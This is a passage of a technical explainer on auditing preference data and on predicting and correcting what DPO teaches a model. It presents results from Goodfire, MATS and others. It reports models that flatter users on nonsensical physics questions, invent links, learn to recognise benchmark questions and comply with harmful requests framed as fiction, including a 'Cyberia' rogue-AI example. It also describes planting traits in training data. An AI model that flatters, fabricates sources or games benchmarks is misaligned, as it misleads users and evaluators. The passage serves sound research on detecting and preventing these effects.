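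Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, measured how much that difference can matter. They used SFT to fine-tune OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned. They then ranked the examples by either gradient-based influence or the harmfulness rating from the safety classifier WildGuard, removed a fifth of them and retrained, with 12 runs per condition.

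| Ranking | Misaligned answers after removing the highest fifth | After removing the lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based influence | 40% | Almost 55% |
| WildGuard | About 45% | 47% |

Removing a random fifth had almost no effect. Since every example was bad advice, there was little for WildGuard to distinguish. In a second dataset, half good advice and half bad, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly (AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the gradient method), but filtering by gradients still changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. Influence scores also worked best on the model that had produced them, as one would expect if an example's effect depends on the model.

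Gradients are therefore worth the extra compute when many examples look equally suspicious and the auditor needs to know which ones matter. They are also the safer choice when the responsible data may look nothing like the behaviour, as with the maths mistakes. Paulo and colleagues found that cosine similarity between gradients worked nearly as well as a method that estimates the Hessian, so an auditor can often skip that estimate, which is the step that takes the most compute.

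Tracing behaviour through activations suits large datasets and repeated searches, especially when the training data resemble the situations in which the behaviour appears. Once an auditor has stored the pair vectors, checking another behaviour takes only a new behaviour vector and one inner product per pair. The OLMo 2 case is the best evidence for using activations on preference data, because it involved a natural behaviour, DPO and retraining, but it covers only one behaviour in one model family. As Kowal and colleagues point out, projection difference and the vector filter need only the model from before fine-tuning, so a developer who already has a vector for the unwanted behaviour can use them before starting the training run.

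These rankings still need to be checked by retraining, with a control that removes the same number of random pairs. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, none of the judges, probes or gradient methods tested beat random removal on most behaviours.

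## Predicting what a preference dataset will change before training

Attribution methods start from a behaviour that someone has already noticed in a trained model. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a July 2026 paper by researchers in the MATS training programme, describes a further limitation. The researchers noticed that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model began to validate users' psychotic beliefs after DPO, so they ranked the DPO pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's activation method. The top pair favoured answering over refusing, which seems to explain the change, but the bottom pair favoured refusing. Some pair will always rank first, so finding a suspicious one there doesn't explain why the pairs at the other end failed to outweigh it.

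Explaining that requires an estimate of what the whole dataset teaches on balance. An auditor who can estimate this can also do so before training, when changing the data takes the least work. The MATS researchers and a team at Goodfire both attempted this. The Goodfire team tested its predictions on policies trained with DPO, and the MATS researchers tested theirs on policies trained with either SFT or DPO. Neither team trained an explicit reward model.

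### Scoring each part of the dataset

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Goodfire method. It runs every preference pair through the SFT model from which DPO will start, then uses an SAE trained on that model's activations to represent each response as a set of active features. Movva and colleagues, who used an SAE on text embeddings, gave each feature a single coefficient for the whole dataset. Bhalla and colleagues instead look for features that are more strongly associated with the chosen response in one part of the data than elsewhere.

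They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and 259,842 pairs from Dolci. The calculation has four steps:

1. *Cluster the features.* The SAE has about 65,000 features, and several of them may split one recognisable behaviour between them. The team grouped features that tend to fire on the same texts, which gave 814 feature clusters.
2. *Cluster the data.* For each pair, they added up how often each feature cluster fires in the two responses together. They set aside the 5% of pairs with the least activity and sorted the rest into 512 data clusters with similar totals. The median data cluster has 401 pairs.
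3. *Score each pair on each feature cluster.* A feature counts as present if it fires on more than 1% of a response's tokens. The score is

   u = (features present only in the chosen response − features present only in the rejected response) / features in the cluster

4. *Compare the inside of each data cluster with the outside.* For every combination of a data cluster and a feature cluster,

   Δ = average u inside the data cluster − average u in the rest of the data

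Suppose a feature cluster for refusals has five features. In one pair, the rejected response contains four of them and the chosen response contains one of those four. The shared feature cancels out, leaving three that appear only in the rejected response, so u = −3/5 = −0.6. If u averages −0.30 among requests for illicit fiction and +0.04 in the rest of the dataset, then Δ = −0.34. The hypothesis is that DPO will make the model refuse such requests less often.

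The second step adds the two responses' activity together so that the labels can't influence the grouping. For example, the chosen response might refuse in one pair about graphic content, and the rejected response might refuse in another. The two pairs have similar totals, so they can fall into the same data cluster, and the test can then measure whether the chosen responses in that cluster tend to be the refusals. If the team had grouped pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses, each cluster would have contained pairs with the same preference, and the test would only have found the pattern used to group them.

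GPT-5-mini writes descriptions of the clusters to help people browse them. These descriptions play no part in the scores.

### Why the comparison is with the rest of the data

Many features lean slightly towards chosen or rejected responses across the whole dataset, so testing whether the average u in a data cluster differs from zero would not show an auditor what is distinctive about that cluster. If u for some formatting feature averages 0.10 everywhere, the test would flag it in nearly all 512 data clusters. Subtracting the average outside the cluster leaves only what is specific to the pairs inside it.

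Bhalla and colleagues give length as an example: if chosen responses are longer, their features have more chances to pass the threshold. But the threshold is a share of the tokens, so length could push the baseline either way. One firing is enough in an 80-token response, while a 500-token response needs six. In either case, the subtraction removes the part of the effect common to the whole dataset.

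But the subtraction also hides preferences shared by every data cluster. If all the clusters favour bold type equally, Δ for bold type is zero in each of them, even though training on the data would probably make the model use more of it. The table of influences for slices and skills has the same weakness, because each of its columns adds up to zero. An auditor therefore needs the plain average for each feature cluster as well as Δ. Goodfire's public viewer for Dolci shows both. It can also rank pairs of data and feature clusters after subtracting both clusters' averages, so that a few very lopsided clusters don't fill the top of the list.

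### The split-half check

The 814 feature clusters and 512 data clusters form about 417,000 combinations, and some will have a large Δ by chance. Bhalla and colleagues therefore split the dataset into even-numbered and odd-numbered rows and compute Δ separately on each half. A combination passes if the two values have the same sign. The default list also leaves out feature clusters with fewer than ten features and data clusters with fewer than 25 pairs.

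Requiring the two halves to agree in sign removes only about half of the combinations with no real effect, because each half is about equally likely to come out positive or negative. Ranking by the smaller of the two absolute values does more to remove noise. A combination with Δ = 0.30 in one half and 0.02 in the other counts as 0.02 and drops down the list.

Neither safeguard accounts for similar pairs. Prompts written from the same template will usually appear in both halves, so the halves can agree without providing independent evidence. Similar pairs also inflate the *z* statistic, which is Δ divided by a standard error that assumes all pairs are independent. Goodfire advises using *z* to rank combinations rather than to calculate the probability that a result arose by chance.

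### Starting from the prompt

A preference for refusals can be good or bad depending on the request. The data teaches a safeguard if chosen responses refuse more often when users ask for dangerous instructions, but over-refusal if they do so when users ask for ordinary advice. To separate these cases, Bhalla and colleagues built a second version of the method that selects pairs by their prompts.

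This version groups features that fire on the same prompts into prompt clusters, and features whose differences between chosen and rejected responses are correlated into response clusters. For each prompt cluster, it takes the pairs whose prompts express that cluster most strongly and computes how far their chosen responses lean towards each response cluster, again compared with the rest of the data. This produces conditional hypotheses, for example that DPO will make the model add more links when a prompt concerns a sensitive topic.

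The prompt view can find much narrower effects than the feature view, but from less data. Many of the prompt clusters it identified each make up only about 0.1% of Dolci, or roughly 260 pairs.

### How well the predictions matched training

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data and then ran one pass of DPO on its preference pairs. They sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO, ran the SAE over both sets, and measured how much each feature cluster changed. They then compared these changes with each cluster's lean towards chosen or rejected responses in the preference data.

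| View | R² between predicted and observed change |
|---|---|
| Feature view | 0.90 |
| Prompt view | 0.58 |

R² is the share of variation in the observed changes that a straight-line fit on the predictions explains. The two figures correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.76. The team expected the prompt view to do worse because a cluster with 0.1% of the pairs may be too small to change the model noticeably.

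An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a calculation that needs no preference training. It shows that features more common in chosen responses generally became more common in the model's own responses. DPO could instead have fitted the pairs through some other difference, as the implicit reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiment did when they learned particular words rather than meanings.

However, the test prompts came from the same dataset as the preference pairs, so the result covers only requests like those the model trained on. It doesn't show that the changes carry over to other kinds of request, where unintended behaviour tends to surprise developers.

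The same SAE supplied both the predictions and the measurements. If a feature cluster is described as "refusal" but partly tracks apologetic wording, the predicted and observed changes can match perfectly without refusals changing as expected. The SAE also fails to capture about 17% of the variance in the model's activations on Dolci, so both the predictions and the measurements miss anything in that remainder.

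A high R² can also depend heavily on a few common features. According to Bhalla and colleagues, the feature view mostly shows formatting, standard refusal phrases and an assistant-like tone, which occur throughout the dataset. If these changed far more than everything else, they could account for much of the fit even if the predictions for rarer features were poor. Computing R² separately for rare feature clusters would show whether this is the case.

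R² also doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes were right. A straight line fits equally well if every feature changes by half or twice the predicted amount, and the slope is known only after training. The method therefore predicts which features will change most, and in which direction, but a developer can't yet use it to forecast that harmful responses will rise from, say, 10% to 15%. One reason is that Δ gives every pair equal weight, while DPO gives much less weight to pairs that the implicit reward already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

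Finally, the two figures come from one model and one dataset, and Bhalla and colleagues report no score for a simpler method, such as one based on text embeddings. The SAE measures how the responses differ in the SFT model's representation, but the idea that training will amplify those differences is still a hypothesis. This weakens Goodfire's argument that the SAE allows a direct measurement, whereas a language model reading the dataset has to guess what training will teach. Comparing the SAE with other methods on the same pairs would show how much it adds.

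Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the method into Silico, a platform it sells to model developers. The company's announcement says the method predicts what reinforcement learning will amplify, but the tests used DPO.

### What the pipeline found in Dolci

The researchers read examples from high-scoring clusters to decide which predictions to test on the trained model. The table lists five undesirable behaviours that became more common in Llama-3.1-8B after DPO on Dolci.

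| Behaviour | What the pairs contained | How the team measured the change |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Chosen responses that complied and rejected ones that refused | Standard tests of refusal |
| Inventing links | Requests for resources on sensitive topics, with a preference for links | Number of links per response |
| Flattery about physics | Pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics questions, with a preference for praise | Ratings by GPT-5.5 from 1 to 7 |
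| Odd fan fiction | Chosen responses that wrote the story and rejected ones that declined | Ratings by GPT-5.5 from 1 to 7 |
| Recognising benchmarks | Details of well-known test datasets | How often the model named a question's source |

The evidence is strongest for weaker refusal, because the team confirmed it with tests that did not use the SAE. Many of the pairs that weaken refusal present a harmful request as fiction. In one, the user describes a lawless world called "Cyberia" and asks a rogue AI to find someone selling a certain substance. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. The DPO model behaved similarly when a user asked how a character in a thriller would have modified a handgun to fire automatically. It tried to help, while the SFT model refused.

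DPO also increased compliance with harmful requests in two OLMo models trained on Dolci and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Tulu 3. The models refused fewer harmless requests too, so some of the change was an improvement, and the data seems to have taught them to refuse less in general. Xiao and Aranguri had earlier found a related problem in OLMo 2, where DPO made the model comply with harmful requests that carried an extra instruction.

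Bhalla and colleagues checked the links by hand and found that nearly all were invented. A team that only counted links might have welcomed the increase, because links look like a sign of helpfulness. Preference labels can easily lead to invented links, because a judge who doesn't open a link can't tell whether it's real.

The physics result shows why the prompt view is useful despite its lower R². Goodfire had expected DPO to increase flattery generally, but scores on general sycophancy tests, which were already high for the SFT model, hardly moved. Flattery increased on nonsensical physics questions, which the SFT model answered neutrally, while the DPO model praised the user. Ordinary sycophancy tests are unlikely to include such questions. However, the team wrote its test prompts to match the cluster in the training data, so it is unclear how far the flattery spreads beyond those prompts.

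One cluster of prompts requests fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and nearby fish die from the smell. The chosen responses describe the scene vividly, while the rejected ones are polite refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. The behaviour does little harm, but an auditor could find it only by searching the data, because nobody would have thought to test for it.

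If a dataset contains benchmark details, a model trained on it may learn to recognise test questions. Its score on those questions may then overstate its ability on new ones, including when an auditor uses the score to check whether some other change to the data did harm.

These are selected successes. Bhalla and colleagues describe them as some of the most interesting and egregious results, and don't say how many other high-scoring predictions they tested or how many failed. An auditor would want those numbers before deciding whether to trust the top of the list. If 45 of the 50 highest-ranked predictions came true, the list would be a reliable guide to what training will do, but if only 10 did, it would be useful mainly for deciding what to test.

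Planting a behaviour in the data gives a check with a known answer. The team rewrote about 5% of both the SFT data and the preference data so that responses mentioned goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses. Goodfire reports that its pipeline identified the problem. However, the paper presents this experiment as a test of corrections, and it used a detector that the team had built from examples of goblin-filled text, so it is weaker evidence that someone who knew nothing about the goblins would have found them.

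Most developers of commercial models don't publish what such an audit needs. Ai2 (2026), the institute that made Dolci, notes that the researchers had access to every chosen and rejected response, the intermediate models and the training recipes. They could therefore change one component and compare the result with the official models. They then tested ways to prevent the unwanted changes, with mixed success.

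### Predicting a ranking of values

The MATS researchers had the broader goal of predicting how a model's *values* would change. Values here are the considerations, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health, that shape the model's answers to subjective questions. They may depend on small differences spread across thousands of pairs, so a change in them need not come from any single cluster.

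The value measurements come from 43,960 questions, each of which forces an implicit choice between two of 265 values. A language model rates from 0 to 6 how strongly an answer favours each of the two values. The value with the higher rating wins the comparison, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the wins and losses into a score for every value.

The team measured OLMo 3 7B's values after each training stage. They changed most during SFT and DPO and least during the final reinforcement learning stage, perhaps because that stage rewarded only answers that a program could check. Values related to safety, such as age-appropriateness, rose during SFT and then fell during DPO, while values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose. This fits the weaker refusals that Bhalla and colleagues found after training on the same preference data.

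The prediction needs only the dataset and the model from before training. For each preference pair, the researchers compute the same vector d as Xiao and Aranguri, the chosen response's activations minus the rejected one's. For each value, they compute a vector v from example responses that express it. The predicted change is

predicted change in a value = average over all pairs of ⟨ d, v ⟩

They also tried text embeddings in place of activations, and gradients of the training loss with respect to the activations. SFT has no rejected response, so the activation method uses the model's own response instead.

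A positive result for one value means little by itself, because v may contain a general component that almost any dataset would match. The researchers therefore predict only the order of the changes, from the value that rises most to the one that falls most. They compare the predicted order with the actual order using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

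In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an earlier and shorter version of the study, Sun, Conmy and Engels report that the correlation was 0.741 for the DPO stage of OLMo 3. In the longer version, correlations across the other models and datasets were generally positive, with some failures. Activations worked best for DPO, and text embeddings worked surprisingly well for SFT on broad datasets.

Embeddings did worse on narrow datasets. Training OLMo on buggy code lowered some of its safety-related values, but an embedding model represents that data much like ordinary programming. The embedding method failed to predict the change, while the activation method's predictions correlated moderately with it. This supports the idea behind both teams' work that the effect of a pair depends partly on how the model being trained represents it.

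### One factor behind many values

The correlation of 0.741 covers 265 values, but it reflects fewer than 265 independent predictions because the values don't change independently. For some of them, the response that best expresses the value is nearly always a refusal. Respect for intellectual property, for example, often means declining to reproduce a text. A model that starts refusing less will score lower on all these values at once.

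Sun and colleagues concluded that most of the change in OLMo's values during DPO came from the model refusing less, and that their method was probably detecting this simpler change. The ranking of refusal-related values also varied among 12 leading models, tending to be high for the Claude models and low for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

If refusal accounted for every change in the 265 values, a method that predicted only whether refusals would rise or fall could get a correlation close to 1 when it was right and close to −1 when it was wrong. A high correlation on a single dataset would then be little better evidence than one correct guess between two options. Positive correlations across many datasets, some of which make a model safer and some less safe, are more convincing.

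The researchers tried to remove this common factor by writing new questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse, with no refusals among the example responses. Changes in value scores were still somewhat related to refusal, but less than before. A model that becomes less cautious seems to change in other ways at the same time. The activation vectors for the values are consistent with this, since much of their variation lies along two directions, one separating safe values from unsafe ones and the other separating emotion from logic.

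The method seems to detect more than refusal in some cases. For some models, its predictions matched the changes better than a ranking of the values by how often they involve refusing. The method also often predicted correctly whether refusals would become more or less common, which that ranking can't show.

Predictions from 1% of a dataset were stable and similar to those from all of it. This is partly because averaging ⟨ d, v ⟩ over the pairs gives the same result as averaging d first and then taking one inner product with v, so the method reduces the whole dataset to a single vector. For a dataset the size of Dolci, 1% is about 2,600 pairs, which is enough to estimate an average well if the signal is present in most of the data. The researchers conclude that the values were spread throughout the datasets.

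The same property makes the method miss rare content. A cluster with 0.1% of the pairs would contribute two or three examples to such a sample, and even in the full dataset it would hardly move the average, so the method could not have found the fan fiction or the physics flattery. Two slices that teach opposite lessons in different situations would also cancel out. Bhalla and colleagues could detect both slices because they score each part of the data separately.

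### Where the value predictions fail

The clearest failure came from the harmless part of HH-RLHF. Its chosen responses are safer than its rejected ones, so the method predicted that DPO would make OLMo safer, but OLMo became less safe. The researchers' explanation is that even the chosen responses are much less safe than what OLMo would have written itself. Chehbouni and colleagues' reading of the dataset supports this, since they classed 44% of a sample of these chosen responses as harmful.

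What DPO teaches therefore depends on the model's starting behaviour as well as the difference between chosen and rejected responses. An auditor can check for this problem before training by sampling the model's responses to the same prompts and comparing them with the chosen ones. Bhalla and colleagues also base their predictions on the chosen and rejected responses alone. This approach may have worked better on Dolci than it would on older data like HH-RLHF.

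The activation method also failed for two of OLMo's SFT stages. It compares each training response with the one the model would produce on its own, but a model that has only been pretrained may not respond meaningfully to a chat prompt. In that case, an auditor can learn little from the comparison about what the training will change.

In another experiment, the researchers split datasets in half according to whether each example agreed with the overall change in values. OLMo became safer after SFT on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, than after SFT on all of it. OLMo also became less safe after DPO on only the less safe half of the helpful part of HH-RLHF than after DPO on that whole part. Less training would normally produce a smaller change, so these larger changes are good evidence that the other half of the data had been reducing the change.

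Training on the opposing half alone produced changes that were smaller and harder to predict than the clear change in the opposite direction that would be expected if only the average mattered. The researchers infer that the strength, coherence and quality of the data also matter, and their method measures none of these. The method also failed to predict how overtly misaligned some Llama models would become after training on narrow sets of financial, medical or sports advice.

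Reversing labels revealed a similar imbalance. The team ran DPO on a subset of OLMo's preference pairs, then on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Swapping reverses each difference vector without changing its length, so the method predicts equal and opposite changes. But the swapped labels, which favoured refusals, changed OLMo's values more, and more predictably, than the original labels did. SFT had already taught OLMo to refuse dangerous requests, and strengthening that tendency seems to have been easier than undoing it.

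The researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations are too simple. The reversed labels suggest that a better method would at least need to estimate how easily the model moves in each direction from where it starts.

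## Removing, relabelling and reweighting data, and what changes

Training on preference data can have the opposite of the predicted effect. For example, DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF made OLMo less safe. An auditor who suspects that certain pairs cause a behaviour can test this by changing those pairs, retraining and measuring the behaviour, and a developer who wants to fix the problem has to run the same experiment.

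### Four changes to the same ten pairs

A developer can drop the suspect pairs, swap their labels, or change how much each slice counts. A fourth option, reward shaping, keeps the data and adjusts the loss so that the model can fit the labels without learning the unwanted preference.

The ten-pair reward model used earlier to explain influence functions shows how these options compare. It scores a response as w × length. Eight of its labels favour the longer response and two favour the shorter one, so training gives w = ln(8/2) = 1.39. Reward shaping adds a fixed bonus of c per unit of length during training and takes it away afterwards:

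loss = −log σ( w × d + c × d )

Here d is the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's. Fitting the labels still requires a total of 1.39 per unit of length, so w only needs to be 1.39 − c.

| Change | w after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 1.39 |
| Drop three pairs that favour the longer response | 0.92 |
| Swap the labels of those three pairs | 0 |
| Give the eight pairs that favour length half weight | 0.69 |
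| Reward shaping with c = 1.39 | 0 |
| Reward shaping with c = 2 | −0.61 |

Dropping suits pairs with no useful information, such as those with garbled responses or arbitrary labels. It doesn't require the developer to decide which response should have been preferred. But dropping a pair discards anything useful in it and has less effect than swapping it. In the example, bringing w to zero takes six removals but only three swaps.

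Swapping labels suits pairs in which the label is plainly wrong and the rejected response is good. In OLMo 2, it reduced harmful compliance more than removing the same pairs did. But swapping can also reward other faults in the rejected response. For example, if a correct refusal lost partly because it was rude, swapping the label also teaches the reward model to favor rudeness.

Reweighting a slice makes sense when it teaches something useful, but too strongly or too weakly. Giving one slice a larger share of the data leaves less for the others, which may weaken the skills that depend on them.

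Reward shaping is most useful when an unwanted preference is spread over many pairs that are otherwise worth keeping. It needs a detector that scores each response for the unwanted concept, and it will also suppress anything else the detector responds to. A bonus that is too large reverses the preference, as in the last row of the table.

Bhalla and colleagues also test three less familiar methods. *Token filtering* keeps a pair but leaves out the words that express the concept. *Activation steering* adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to produce the unwanted habit, such as heavy use of bold type, and removes the instruction after training. Like the bonus c, steering and inoculation provide another way to account for the labels, so fitting them requires less change to the model's own behaviour.

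### What a retraining check needs

The baseline is a model trained on the unchanged data with the same settings. If the unwanted behaviour appeared during preference training, the auditor should also measure the model from before that stage. The two measurements make it possible to express the result as a recovery rate:

recovery = (rate after ordinary training − rate after the changed training) / (rate after ordinary training − rate before training)

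A recovery of 0% means the change had no effect, and 100% means the behaviour returned to its earlier level.

As with leaving out a slice, the auditor needs a control that makes the same kind of change to the same number of random pairs. This control is particularly important for swaps, because wrong labels weaken every preference in the data. Swapping three random pairs in the ten-pair example would lower w from 1.39 to about 0.5 on average. Without the control, a developer might attribute an effect to the careful selection of pairs when it came mostly from added noise.

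Both the training runs on the changed data and the control runs need several seeds. The auditor should also test behaviours that the change did not target. For example, a change that reduces sycophancy but also halves how often the model answers medical questions would look like a success if the auditor tested only for sycophancy.

### Swapping labels in LMArena

Movva and colleagues tried swapping preference labels on an explicit reward model. Their analysis of LMArena had shown that voters reject refusals, including correct refusals of toxic requests. They took the pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the modified data.

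The reward model got 8.9% of the safety prompts in RewardBench 2 right with the original labels and 46.2% right after 1,000 swaps. The 37% gain reported in the paper's abstract is this difference in percentage points.

Random guessing scores 25% on this test, so the original model had learned to prefer the wrong responses. Random label noise could have raised its score towards 25%, but probably not far above it. The result is good evidence that these particular pairs mattered, although the model still got more than half of its safety judgements wrong.

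Accuracy on the other skills stayed within the baseline's 95% confidence interval. That interval comes from resampling the test prompts, so it doesn't account for differences between training runs. It is also wide for small domains such as instruction following, where a loss of several points could go unnoticed.

Relabelling also changes evaluation, because developers use LMArena's votes to rank language models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the rankings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The original votes still accurately recorded what visitors preferred.

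### Correcting labels for factuality

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, swapped labels to make policies trained with DPO more accurate. They started from the Skywork preference data and had GPT-4o-mini mark every response as factual or hallucinated. They also had a language model write subtly false versions of correct answers to provide more contrast. Whenever the chosen response was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two.

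The final dataset had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them only the chosen response was factual, in 15,000 both responses were, and in 10,000 neither was.

They combined the swaps with a second change, which subtracts a penalty λ from the margin of each pair whose responses differ in factuality:

loss = −log σ( β × (m − λ) )

Here m is log(π/π₀) for the chosen response minus log(π/π₀) for the rejected one, and DPO multiplies this difference by β. The penalty is a form of reweighting. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has learned a pair well, with m = 40. Ordinary DPO gives that pair a weight of 0.02. With λ = 100, the value the team used, its weight is 0.998. Pairs that contrast a true answer with a false one therefore keep nearly their full weight long after ordinary DPO would have reduced it.

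The table shows the hallucination rate, which is the share of test responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Ordinary DPO | Swaps only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

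Swapping alone helped every model by two to six percentage points. The penalty alone helped every model except Gemma more than swapping did. Qwen3 8B and Qwen2 7B have identical figures for the penalty on all three measures in the paper, which may be a copying error. Chaduvula and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds for one small Llama model. Its rate fell from 41.3% to 29.2% with both changes, a drop far larger than the variation between seeds.

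GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may have learned to produce what it rates as factual. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions need no judge, and on these the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50.0% before preference training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after DPO with both changes. For that model, at least, the improvement isn't just an artefact of the judge. On AlpacaEval's more ordinary prompts, hallucination rates were already low for most models and changed little, and Qwen3 8B became slightly less factual and less helpful.

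The judge also seems to mix factuality with harmlessness. In one published example, a user asked for a playful guide to getting divorced without lawyers or the authorities noticing. The ordinary DPO model complied, and the judge gave it 1 out of 10 for factuality on the grounds that its answer promoted illegal and unethical behaviour. If the judge applied the same standard to the training pairs, the swaps taught refusal as well as accuracy. Chaduvula and colleagues see the increase in refusals as a sign that the two goals are complementary, but it could be a side effect of the labelling.

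They also tried dropping the 10,000 pairs in which both responses were hallucinated, and concluded that keeping them gives better results, but their figures are mixed. Without those pairs, the hallucination rate was higher for three models and lower for two, while the average factuality score was higher for four of the five. A developer who drops such pairs may lose little, but this experiment doesn't settle the question.

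### Filtering and rebalancing a mix

Djuhera and colleagues changed the make-up of a whole dataset. They first ran DPO on each of five public datasets with the same settings. Tulu 3 gave the highest average score across 14 benchmarks for all eight models they tested. They then tried to beat it with UltraMix, a smaller mix drawn from all five datasets.

An independent reward model scored every response. In four of the datasets, it agreed with the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. The researchers used these scores, along with their tags for task and prompt quality, to build the mix in three steps:

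1. They kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt that wasn't very easy, in which the chosen response outscored the rejected one. They also removed duplicates and pairs whose chosen response scored low for its dataset, with a stricter cut-off for code. This left 170,000 pairs.
2. They added 17,000 maths and coding pairs in which the reward model agreed with the label.
3. They added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high-scoring responses but only average prompts.

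| Test | Tulu 3 (about 273,000 pairs) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: instruction following | 80.4 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama 8B: programming (HumanEval) | 67.2 | 65.6 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 8B: competition maths | 22.7 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 23.6 |
| Llama 8B: TruthfulQA | 56.8 | 61.5 | 63.9 | 63.3 |
| Llama 8B: average of 14 tests | 54.0 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 7B: average of 14 tests | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.6 | 62.1 |

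Filtering by quality and reward raised Llama's average score slightly, mainly because its TruthfulQA score rose by almost five points. But it lowered instruction following and programming scores on both models, which a developer looking only at the average would have missed. The later additions reversed these losses, and the final mix beat Tulu 3 on all eight models with 30% fewer pairs. Djuhera and colleagues also tested the filters separately and report that none was enough on its own.

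The third step had a surprisingly large effect for 3,000 pairs, less than 2% of the mix. It raised the average for each of the eight models by 0.2 to 0.7 points. A gain this small on one model could be luck, but gains on all eight are unlikely to be. Adding 3,000 random pairs instead would show whether the type of pair mattered.

Djuhera and colleagues attribute the gains partly to a better balance of tasks, but the published proportions don't match the recipe. Maths and coding made up 42% of the mix after the first step, so adding 17,000 more such pairs should have raised their share to about 47%, yet the paper reports 37%. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment shows that the final mix works better, but not which change in proportions was responsible.

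The researchers also chose the additions after seeing where the first version did badly, then tested the new versions on the same benchmarks. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those tests. None of the 14 benchmarks measures refusals, so an unintended effect on safety could have gone unnoticed. Filtering by a reward model's scores has a related risk, because it removes pairs whose labels conflict with those scores, even when the scores are wrong.

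### Targeting one formatting habit

DPO on Dolci makes Llama-3.1-8B use more bold type, emojis, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues used these five habits to measure off-target effects, because a program can count them without a judge. They aimed an intervention at each habit in turn, retrained the model, and measured the recovery rate for all five. They repeated this for several combinations of method and detector.

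Token filtering and reward shaping worked best. With a suitable detector, they brought formatting back close to its level before DPO, generally with little loss of accuracy on a set of reasoning, maths and exam questions. But most methods that reduced the target habit also reduced the other four habits. For example, trying to remove emojis could also remove tables.

The cause is probably the detector. Suppose the labels reward bold type with a weight of b and tables with a weight of t, and a detector meant for bold type responds half as strongly to tables. Reward shaping with strength c then leaves the model with

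weight on bold type = b − c

weight on tables = t − c/2

Unless the developer has a better detector, removing the preference for bold type will also reduce the preference for tables. Bhalla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations. A probe trained to find one habit behaved more like a general detector of decorated text.

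Detectors built from SAE features had smaller off-target effects but removed less of the target habit. An SAE may split a habit into several narrow features, such as bold type in ordinary text and bold type in mathematical documents. A detector that uses only one of these features will miss the rest of the habit. Combining all the relevant features might remove more of it, but this requires finding them first.

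A developer who wants plainer answers may welcome the off-target effect, since all five habits disappear at once, but one who wants to keep tables needs the narrower detector.

Besides the goblins, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence in the training data, then tried to keep the model from learning them. Token filtering was less reliable than the other methods for these traits, probably because a formal tone runs through a whole response and can't be removed by deleting a few words.

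### Restoring refusals

The same team then tried to stop DPO from weakening refusals. They first found a direction in the SFT model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and scored every response in the dataset by how strongly it pointed that way. For filtering, they removed up to 5% of the pairs, starting with those in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal and the chosen one least. For reward shaping, they trained with

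loss = −log σ( margin + λ × (s(chosen) − s(rejected)) )

where s is the refusal score, the margin comes from DPO's implicit reward, and λ is negative. If the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses, the extra term is positive. The loss then treats the pair as already learned and gives it little weight. If the chosen response refuses, the term is negative and the pair gets more weight. With λ = −2 and a score difference of 2 in either direction, a pair that would start with a weight of 0.5 starts with 0.02 if it favours compliance and 0.98 if it favours refusal.

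The table shows the best setting for each method. Accuracy is the average over 17 reasoning, maths and exam tasks.

| Model | Training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before DPO | 15.7% | 88.8% | 40.4% |
| | Ordinary DPO | 21.7% | 98.8% | 43.4% |
| | Filtering | 15.6% | 96.0% | 42.9% |
| | Reward shaping | 4.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
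| OLMo 3 7B | Before DPO | 12.0% | 89.6% | 54.1% |
| | Ordinary DPO | 13.2% | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| | Filtering | 5.8% | 93.2% | 63.3% |
| | Reward shaping | 1.4% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Before DPO | 9.0% | 90.0% | 58.8% |
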